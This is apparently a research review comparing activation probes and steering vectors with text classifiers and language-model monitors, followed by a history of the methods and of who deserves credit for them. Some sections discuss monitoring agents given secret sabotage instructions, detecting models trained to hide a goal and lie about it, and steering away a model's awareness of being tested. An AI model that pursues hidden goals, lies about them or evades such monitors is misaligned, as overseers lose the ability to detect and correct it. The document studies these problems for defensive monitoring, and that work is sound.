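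The probe on a different model is the most informative comparison because it has the same labels and kind of input as the probe on the monitored model, and lacks only a connection to that model.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The text classifier does as well as the probe on the monitored model | The words give the answer away, and the internals add no accuracy |
| Both probes beat the text classifier and score about the same | Activations summarise text well, whichever model computes them. The probe works as a text classifier and tells us little about the monitored model |
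| A probe beats the prompted answer of the same model | The activations hold information that the answer leaves out, or the labels taught the probe something that the prompt didn't explain |
| The probe on the monitored model beats all the alternatives | That model's own computation adds something that the text doesn't supply |

How much access to the internals should matter depends on the property being detected. Any good enough reader should be able to judge from a request whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. But whether a model believes what it is saying is a fact about the model. If two models write the same sentence and only one is lying, neither a text classifier nor a probe on a third model that reads the text can tell the cases apart, because the input is identical in both.

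These comparisons also tend to put prompted models at a disadvantage. The probe learns the labellers' criteria from thousands of labels, while the prompted model has to infer them from a sentence or two. Fine-tuning the language model on the same labels would be fairer, but few studies do it.

### Probes and word counts

A probe for harmful requests might only be detecting alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same vocabulary. For example, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process with one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos compared the probe with a text classifier, a logistic regression on short sequences of characters, and tested both on types of prompt absent from their training data.

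The text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and probes on four base models reached between 0.878 and 0.931. The probes' advantage shrank on prompts from a second benchmark, where the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Earlier in 2026, Cheng Wang, Zeming Wei and colleagues had reported that simple word-count classifiers matched their probes for malicious requests, and that both failed on new kinds of data.

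The XSTest result shows that activations carry meaning beyond vocabulary. This is unsurprising, since a language model has learned far more about language than anyone could learn from 450 prompts. The result doesn't show that the meaning is specific to one model. The four probes come close to providing the missing comparison, because each used a different model's activations on the same prompts and they reached similar accuracy on XSTest. The labels, which mark the requests a well-behaved model should refuse, were also the same for all four.

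### Probes and language-model monitors

A character-counting classifier is a weak baseline. Developers can also monitor conversations by having a second language model read them, and two studies compared probes with this method.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used synthetic conversations for training and tested the probes on six datasets that differed from the training data. The best probes learned which tokens to give most weight. Their average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and they used about a millionth of the compute.

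The average obscures the probes' weakness at strict thresholds. When McKenzie and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. Asking Llama 3.3 70B directly also worked better than reading its activations with a probe trained on synthetic data. The probe did better only after further training on examples from the test settings, which the fine-tuned language models didn't get.

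Google DeepMind has put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the work informed the monitoring of public versions of Gemini. The probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of the study's language-model monitors was the same model with a detection prompt, so the study also compares reading a model's activations with prompting it.

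| Classifier | Overall weighted error | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% |
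| Plain linear probe | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it is much lower than the miss rates. By this measure, the selected probe is comparable to the two stronger language models and better than the smallest.

The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up one nine-thousandth of the average. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. That solved the problem without training on long prompts, which would have multiplied the training cost by 22.

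More complicated formulas gain less when the prompts are ordinary. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, began with a linear probe and added products of two or more activation entries:

$$s = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \dots$$

On four models, the plain linear probe scored 83 to 88 at detecting harmful prompts, measured by F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases with false alarms. Adding the terms up to fifth order raised the score by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. The formula also shows exactly how much each pair of entries contributed to a verdict, though the researchers admit that the pairs are hard for people to interpret.

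In both monitoring studies, the labels came mostly from reading the text. GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes conversations, and security experts labelled many of the prompts for Gemini. A good enough reader can therefore do these tasks from the text, and a probe can at best match that reader more efficiently. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether internals offer anything besides efficiency.

### A probe on a different model

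In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes to detect answers that make claims their source documents don't support. The probes read the activations of an "observer" model that was given the documents, the question and the finished answer. The answers came from six other models, including GPT-4, whose activations outsiders can't see.

Across four observers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. The best text classifier, a smaller network trained on the same labelled answers, reached 0.864. Averaging its score with the best probe's raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the two made partly different mistakes. At the default threshold, though, the text classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.792 to 0.763.

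These probes can't have revealed anything about the models that wrote the answers, because they had no access to those models' internals. They are good text classifiers that use a language model to represent the text. Earlier probes used the writing models' own activations and scored between 0.803 and 0.857, but those tests had a different design, so we can't say whether such access would have helped here.

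Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims. The prompted scores ranged from 0.418, which is worse than guessing, to 0.728. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a similar gap for models reviewing code. Probes were 72% to 77% accurate, while the same models' yes-or-no answers were near chance. Both papers present this gap as evidence that activations contain information the answer lacks. That is probably right, but the probes had learned from labelled examples of the same kind as the test data, and the prompted models hadn't. Fine-tuned models might have learned to use that information in their answers.

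Some properties may be harder to read from another model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trains probes to predict which steps in a model's reasoning are important. A probe trained on GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, was 78.3% accurate on that model's activations. When the researchers converted the same activations to fit probes from four other models, accuracy fell to between 54% and 62%. This suggests that the models encode importance differently, but it doesn't show that the other models lack the information, because a new probe trained on another model's activations might have found it.

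### Lies and hidden goals

Reading internals should help most with deception, since a liar's text is meant to mislead, but in many tests of deception probes the text reveals the deception. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that well-known probes on Llama 3.3 70B separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, but the deception was visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning. The probes also responded to some scenarios that were merely about deception. The paper describes a better measure, the black-to-white boost, which is how much a text monitor improves when it is also given the probe's scores.

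Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a much larger training set, with 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model says something it knows to be false. They first used the probes to monitor AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On one benchmark, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. On another benchmark, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

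The difference was larger at strict thresholds. With false alarms limited to 1%, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after the sabotage began than a monitor using the Kimi K3 model did. These results are impressive for a method that takes little compute, but the gap may overstate what the internals add, because the language models weren't trained for the task and had no access to the agent's reasoning. Some of the probes were also small neural networks that took input from many layers and tokens. On Kimi K3, these reached 0.98, while averaging linear probes from several layers gave 0.89.

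Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probe on lies that the text could not reveal. They used versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. Another model reading the transcripts could not match this, because nothing in them distinguishes the two cases.

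This is the clearest evidence that a probe can depend on the monitored model, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to look at the hidden layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. This self-report score uses only the model's output probabilities. Across eight versions with hidden goals, the score's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. This test required access to the lying model, but either its activations or its output probabilities were enough. For monitoring sabotage, however, the best probes caught more than the self-report score did.

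*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure what the original computation adds. Its monitors had to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in retrieved data, had changed the model's answer. They were small trained additions to the model's weights. They became active only after the conversation had ended, and could read everything the model had computed during it.

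Other monitors, trained on the same labels, read a second run of the same model on an altered transcript. One alteration paraphrased the text, another kept the words but put the whole conversation in a single message, and another added a note that this was a replay.

Across four models, monitors given the original run had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Those given paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91, but the best of the altered runs came within 0.014 of the original. A much simpler measure, how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 without using any hidden layers.

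The original run mattered more for examples where paraphrasing the text changed what the model did. That makes sense, because a second run predicts the first poorly when small changes in wording alter the outcome. The experiment didn't test whether a different model could have made the predictions, since every run used the monitored model. Oldfield and colleagues cite other studies in which methods that read activations had no consistent advantage over methods that read only text.

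### What a probe costs

The case for probes on cost is much stronger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has activations with 3,584 entries. Scoring one token with a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition per entry:

$$2 \times 3{,}584 = 7{,}168 \text{ operations}$$

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a separate monitor with 9 billion parameters needs

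$$2 \times 9{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 18 \text{ billion operations}$$

or about 2.5 million times as many. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, that is about 7 million operations against 18 trillion.

Developers can also combine the two by sending a conversation to the language model only when the probe is unsure. If that happens for a share $q$ of the tokens, the average cost per token is about

$$7{,}168 + q \times 18 \text{ billion}$$

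With $q$ at 8%, this comes to 1.44 billion operations, a twelfth of the number needed to use the language model every time. Kramár and colleagues found that such a combination could make fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Probes save compute only because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The observers in *Grounding Probes* had to read every answer from the beginning, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds, while the probe itself took less than half a millisecond. A probe on a different model therefore takes about as much compute as asking that model a question. The calculation also leaves out labeling. To detect something new, a developer using a language model can rewrite the prompt, but a probe needs a new set of labeled examples.

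Reusing computation that a model has already done is an engineering success, and the work on Gemini shows how much this can achieve without anyone understanding what the activations mean. The largest improvements in that work came from better ways of combining scores across tokens, and an automated search program found one of the best designs.

The saving is possible because a weighted sum of a model's activations can detect properties such as harmful intent, and interpretability can claim credit for that finding. But it appears to hold for many models, so it is a finding about language models in general, and a developer learns little from it about the particular model they are monitoring.

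### What is left for steering

Steering doesn't have the same computational advantage. A steering vector adds 3,584 numbers per token at one layer, which takes almost no computation, but a written instruction doesn't take much either. If the instruction is 50 tokens long and the reply is 500, the instruction adds roughly a tenth to the computation, and less if the developer stores the result of processing it and reuses that. Prompting also steered better on AxBench, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants a model to talk about a given subject.

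Steering is more useful when an instruction would defeat its own purpose. A tester can't easily tell a model to stop suspecting a test, because assuring it that the situation is real raises the possibility that it isn't. Anthropic's steering vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced this suspicion without adding anything to the prompt.

The vector has to represent the intended concept, though. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computes difference-in-means directions between testing and deployment contexts at each of a model's 80 layers. It then compares these directions as detectors with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. If test prompts were simply longer than deployment prompts, subtracting the direction might change how the model responds to length without affecting its evaluation awareness.

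Prompting also can't replace steering in a causal test, because changing the wording alters the activations at every layer. To find out whether one direction affects the answer, a researcher has to change that direction and keep the input fixed. Instructions may also fail when a model follows them poorly, as with base models, or when they conflict with its training. Zou and colleagues' honesty vector succeeded where instructions had failed, but researchers would need to repeat the comparison on current models.

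A model may be able to detect steering. In a preliminary experiment, Oldfield and colleagues inserted a random vector into Qwen3-14B, adding it in some runs and subtracting it in others. Monitors trained to distinguish the two cases could do so from the model's internal state alone. Steering therefore leaves traces in the later computation, and testers can't assume that a model is unable to detect it just because the prompt hasn't changed. But because the monitors needed training, the result doesn't show that an ordinary model would notice.

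## Who should get the credit

Researchers from several fields can claim linear probes and steering vectors as their own work. Their claims rest on five different grounds:

- They invented the method.
- They predicted that it would work.
- They showed that it works on large models.
- They supplied the people and tools.
- They put it to use.

A group that invents a method deserves less credit for the method's later success if someone else was about to invent it.

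### Word vectors and the first probes

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept became popular through word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple models to predict words from their neighbours and kept the vectors the models learned. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". They called this somewhat surprising and credited the technique to an earlier paper.

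They then designed models to strengthen the pattern and wrote about 19,500 analogy questions to measure it. With the same training data and vectors of the same length, the new model that did best on questions about meaning answered 55% of them correctly, compared with 9% for an older recurrent network. The pattern therefore depended heavily on how researchers trained the vectors.

By 2016, researchers were using directions to measure a concept and remove it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then ranked occupations along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protégé at the male end. They then edited the vectors so that neutral words such as "nurse" would be equally close to "he" and "she", while "father" kept its link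 to "man". Schmidt had independently proposed removing gender from word vectors. This work included much of what people now do with a model's activations, although a word vector, unlike an activation, stays the same in every sentence.

Probes came from the same field. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces them to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and other properties. Others soon applied the idea to the internal states of translation systems, and Alain and Bengio proposed it for image classifiers at about the same time.

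Language-processing researchers had also used a probe to change a model's output by 2018. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used the probes' gradients to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment made the model better at choosing matching verbs in test sentences and had little effect on ordinary text.

Probing researchers have a weaker claim to have put their method to use. By 2021, Belinkov had found few cases where probing showed people how to improve a model. One was a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately, a design partly inspired by probing results.

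### From concept vectors to steering vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues combined word-vector directions and probes in their work on image networks, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which cites both Mikolov's work and Alain and Bengio's. To find a direction for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on striped images from its activations on random ones. They called the classifier's weight vector $v$ a concept activation vector.

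They then measured how much the network's "zebra" score would change if its activation moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the activation for picture $x$, $h(a)$ is the zebra score, and $\nabla h(a)$ lists how fast the score rises with each entry of $a$. If $\nabla h(a)$ is (2, −1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The share of zebra pictures with a positive $S$ measures how consistently the concept raises the score.

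Kim and colleagues recognised that even a random set of pictures yields a vector. They therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and rejected it unless the results were consistent. They checked whether the network's output was sensitive to the concept, a stricter test than whether a probe could detect it.

Steering has several ancestors too. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* names some of its own:

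- By 2016, researchers could add a smile to a generated face by shifting an image model's internal state along a direction.
- In 2020, the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute.
- In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model, but had to run an optimiser for every new vector.

The 2023 paper's method, activation addition, replaced the optimiser with a subtraction. It takes a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's, and adds the result to the model's activations while it writes. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. Activation addition also lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an open model, from 0.134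 to 0.112, while prompting raised it to 0.200. But the steered text was less fluent than the original.

Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention at about the same time. They used linear probes to choose which attention heads to steer, and pushed the model towards truthful answers. Zou and colleagues' representation engineering followed later in 2023, as did Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes another variant, which averages the activations on a set of target texts and subtracts the average over all the training data.

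Zou and colleagues acknowledged much of this history. They cite word vectors, probes, concept activation vectors and activation addition, and say they go beyond activation addition by using both reading and control experiments to learn about the model. Belinkov still complained publicly in 2023 that their paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still lists probing among the older approaches and says representation engineering "takes a different approach". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats representation engineering and activation engineering as two names for one field.

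Researchers today tend to credit recent work. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for example, cites three works for the difference-in-means approach, all of which first appeared in 2023. Those citations are reasonable for the approach's use in language models, but subtracting one class mean from another is much older and was already part of linear discriminant analysis.

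### Whether any theory predicted linear directions

*From Stories to Features* (2026) summarises the usual history of the linear representation hypothesis. It traces the idea to word-vector arithmetic, credits Park and colleagues with formalising it in 2023, and explains it by superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. In this history, the observation came nine years before the explanation. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) still called it a mystery that very different training methods produced similar linear patterns.

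Superposition explains only how so many concepts can share the same space, given the assumption that concepts are directions. Park and colleagues clarified what "linear" means and how reading a direction relates to steering with it. Their work helps people test whether concepts are directions, but it isn't a prediction made in advance.

Alain and Bengio had part of an explanation in 2016. An image classifier's last layer makes its decision with a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations there to be linearly separable. The training objective doesn't require this in the middle layers, and they were surprised by how steadily linear separability increased with depth. Their reasoning gives grounds to expect good probes at the end of a network, but the harmful-intent probe and most steering vectors use layers well before the end.

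*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, a February 2026 preprint, tries to derive linear directions from the design of a language model. The final output layer reads the activation by matrix multiplication, and so do the parts of the attention heads that copy information between tokens. Suppose that a linear step of this kind can recover some feature $f$ in every context $c$, for example whether the text is about France. Then there is a fixed vector $w$ for which

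$$w \cdot h(c) = g(f(c))$$

where $h(c)$ is the activation and $g$ turns the feature's value into a number. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$w \cdot \left(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\right) = 0$$

The difference between the two activations must therefore be orthogonal to $w$. For example, "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and "France" may have very different activations, but both must have the same dot product with $w$.

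The algebra is sound, but the argument assumes most of what it is meant to explain. It assumes that a weighted sum can recover the feature in every context, which is the same as assuming that a perfect linear probe exists. It can't establish whether harmful intent or truth is such a feature. It also applies only to reading the feature. The best direction for steering may differ, just as the difference in means differs from the best probe when noise is correlated.

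The preprint's experiment better supports the idea that architecture matters. The researchers trained a small network to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96, and replaced the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the probe then succeeded. Training alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. This bears on the rival explanation of Jiang and colleagues (2024), who attribute linear directions to next-word prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. But a two-layer network doing arithmetic is very different from a language model processing a request for help with a crime.

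The preprint also makes a prediction that could have failed. If the token "France" has the direction for France, its activation should work as a probe without labelled data. In Llama 3 8B, this method identified implied countries with 83% accuracy and animal classes with 84%, but emotions with only 52%. Guessing would score 20% or less on each. These figures come from the single best attention head for each task, so they are somewhat higher than a user could expect.

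Researchers are still trying to explain the pattern. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies how the representations develop during training. These theories all came after researchers first found the pattern, so none of them predicted it. Word-vector researchers have the best claim to have given others a reason to expect it in larger models.

Mechanistic researchers can still say they assumed linear directions before the benchmark results. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, often without stating it. Work on sparse autoencoders is one example. The assumption looks good, but researchers who used probes and steering vectors made it too, and their work didn't also depend on an unsupervised method finding the right directions.

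### Two communities with the same methods

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains why two groups of researchers now claim the same tools. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers, and it first appeared publicly in 2020. Most interpretability research on images then used saliency maps, and Olah wanted to distinguish them from the study of circuits, which was a new approach in that field.

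When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, an interpretability community was already well established there. Language-processing researchers had held an interpretability workshop since 2018, and had used probes, studied single neurons and tested their findings with interventions. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field because they worried that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, which many of the established researchers didn't read. When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, people in the established community complained that they were reinventing existing methods.

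As a result, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, people use "mechanistic" in four ways:

| Meaning | What it covers | The harmful-intent probe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No, because nobody tested what the model does with the information |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the mechanistic interpretability community | Yes, because of the team that ran it |
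| Broad cultural | All interpretability research on AI, especially language models | Yes, on most definitions of interpretability |

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote before the harmful-intent study, so the verdicts in the last column are inferred from the definitions. They do describe both supervised probes and sparse autoencoders as ways of projecting a model's activations onto interpretable directions, and they say both are open to the old objections to probing. By that description, the benchmarks compared two methods of the same kind.

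The cultural meaning of "mechanistic" can produce odd classifications. Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. In a 2022 guide, Nanda classified this technique as mechanistic but credited it to a paper he classified as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that researchers had used it two years before that paper.

Their account of the history isn't neutral, because both had published in the older literature that they say newcomers overlooked. But they also credit the mechanistic community with much of the field's growth and popularity. They sort people by professional network and background, which doesn't work equally well for everyone. Martin Wattenberg, for instance, co-wrote both the 2017 paper on concept activation vectors and the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues.

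One response has been to define mechanistic interpretability more strictly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the term for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to real entities within it, trace causes and make testable predictions. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), says that these explanations must follow a continuous causal chain instead of reporting statistical correlations. A probe's accuracy would not meet this standard, and a steering result might form part of an explanation but would leave most of the chain missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish mechanistic from concept-based interpretability without suggesting that the latter is less useful.

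*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead plays down the division. It says the clash led to a productive dialogue and that the goal of AI safety unites the two communities. The second claim fits poorly with Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, in which concern about catastrophic risk was one of the main things that set the newcomers apart.

### Dividing the credit for three successes

The table shows how the five grounds apply to three results: DeepMind's harmful-intent probe, the prompt-pair vector that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the difference-in-means direction that Soligo and colleagues found for emergent misalignment. The entries are judgements. "Top-down interpretability" includes activation addition, although it slightly predates representation engineering.

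| Success | Probing literature | Top-down interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Ordinary machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-intent probe | Invention | Some prediction | Demonstration, people and, through later probes, use | Logistic regression and the model |
| Sonnet 4.5 steering vector | Earlier experiments in changing activations | Invention and some prediction | Demonstration, people, tools and use | Earlier vector arithmetic in image models |
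| Emergent-misalignment direction | Methods for testing directions by removing them | Invention and demonstration, judged by method | An explanation, from a sparse autoencoder | Discovery of the behaviour, and the statistics behind the method |

For the harmful-intent probe, the probing literature deserves the credit for inventing the method. The top-down programme has a slightly stronger claim to having predicted that it would work, because Zou and colleagues had reported a consistent internal concept of harmfulness in 2023 and found that logistic regression classified well on another concept. Mechanistic interpretability has a weak claim on prediction, since DeepMind's researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to have the advantage on unfamiliar prompts. But they ran the test and published the result, which was unfavourable to their own tool. Engels, who co-led the 113-task study, later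 worked on the probes for Gemini, so the mechanistic community also deserves some credit for putting probes to use.

Anthropic's steering vector used nearly the same method as activation addition, with one pair of contrasting prompts and a subtraction. Top-down researchers therefore have the better claim to the method. Anthropic's interpretability team contributed the decision to apply it to a commercial model's suspicion of being tested, as part of a safety audit. Someone who cares about inventing methods would give most of the credit to the 2023 work on steering, while most of it would go to Anthropic if the concern is safer releases.

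Credit for the work on emergent misalignment is harder to divide because it includes several achievements. Betley and colleagues discovered the behaviour without needing access to activations. Soligo and colleagues' simple average was enough to control it, so mechanistic decomposition contributed little there. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder deserves more credit for helping to explain why bad code leads to malicious answers, because its latents suggested the persona explanation. Neither Soligo and colleagues' nor OpenAI's published result amounts to routine use in a safety system, so nobody has earned much credit for practical use.

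Ordinary machine learning deserves some credit for all three. It supplied the models, and a linear probe can be only as good as the activations it is trained on. Because language models improved between 2016 and 2025 while logistic regression stayed the same, some of what looks like progress in probing is probably progress in the models. But this doesn't favour one interpretability programme over another, because all of them depend on the same models.

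### Whether the successes would have come anyway

Researchers often arrived at these methods independently and at about the same time. Two studies introduced probes for word vectors in 2015, and Alain and Bengio soon proposed them for images. Bolukbasi's team and Schmidt each thought of removing gender from word vectors. Activation addition and inference-time intervention appeared within months of each other, and two groups found directions for emergent misalignment at almost the same time. Because this happened repeatedly, probably no single team was essential.

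It is less clear that a whole programme was unnecessary. The teams that found steering vectors in 2023 were reading much of the same literature, so their discoveries weren't fully independent. The simple method also took a long time to appear. By 2018, language-processing researchers were using probes to change activations, and word-vector subtraction was already five years old, yet Subramani and colleagues were still using an optimiser to find steering vectors in 2022. Safety researchers' interest in controlling models may have sped up the discovery, but capable open models spread at about the same time and could explain the timing equally well.

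Any engineer with labelled prompts and access to the activations could easily have trained the harmful-intent probe without any work on circuits or autoencoders. But DeepMind's researchers trained theirs as a baseline for sparse autoencoders, and without the autoencoders they would have had less reason to make the comparison. Mechanistic interpretability therefore gets some counterfactual credit for drawing attention to probes, even though the autoencoders performed worse than the probes.

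Interpretability deserves more credit in the case of Sonnet 4.5, because the experiment was less likely to happen without it. The method was simple, but someone with access to the model and a habit of steering it had to be curious enough to try this concept before release. Anthropic had such people because it had invested in interpretability. A safety team without that background could now copy the experiment, but might not have thought of it.

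Sparse autoencoders weren't needed to find the direction for emergent misalignment, because Soligo and colleagues found it without them. Explaining the misalignment might have taken longer without them, although o3-mini's written reasoning also contained hints of a persona.

### Whether a team's name should count

Much of the mechanistic interpretability community's claim to these successes depends on who did the work. DeepMind's interpretability team ran the harmful-intent study, and Anthropic's ran the steering experiments. If that is enough for credit, both results count for mechanistic interpretability, even though neither explains a mechanism.

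Crediting a research programme with whatever its members use is a poor way to judge a theory or a method. A team that believes in sparse autoencoders can try a linear probe, find that it works better, and still report a success for its programme. As long as its members used whatever worked, no experiment could count against the programme. The same objection applies when supporters of top-down interpretability claim every method that reads activations. Nanda's team has avoided this mistake by saying that its current approach is not mechanistic interpretability, so crediting mechanistic interpretability with the team's newer work would contradict the team's own description of it.

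The name matters more to someone choosing whom to fund. Researchers who abandon a favourite tool after a fair test have shown good judgement, which should carry over to their next project. A grant to DeepMind's team in 2024 would have paid for autoencoders that performed worse than probes and for the comparison that showed this. The funder could reasonably count the grant as a success without giving the programme's original theory any credit.

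Labels also affect who gets funded. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that charities have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and that students ask prospective supervisors for it by name. Language-processing researchers therefore have a reason to adopt the term for work they were already doing. If funders then credit every good result to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, they may fund more circuit research because of a success that came from logistic regression. A funder can reduce this risk by asking applicants which method produced a past result, what the simplest alternative scored, and whether anyone outside the team could have done the same.
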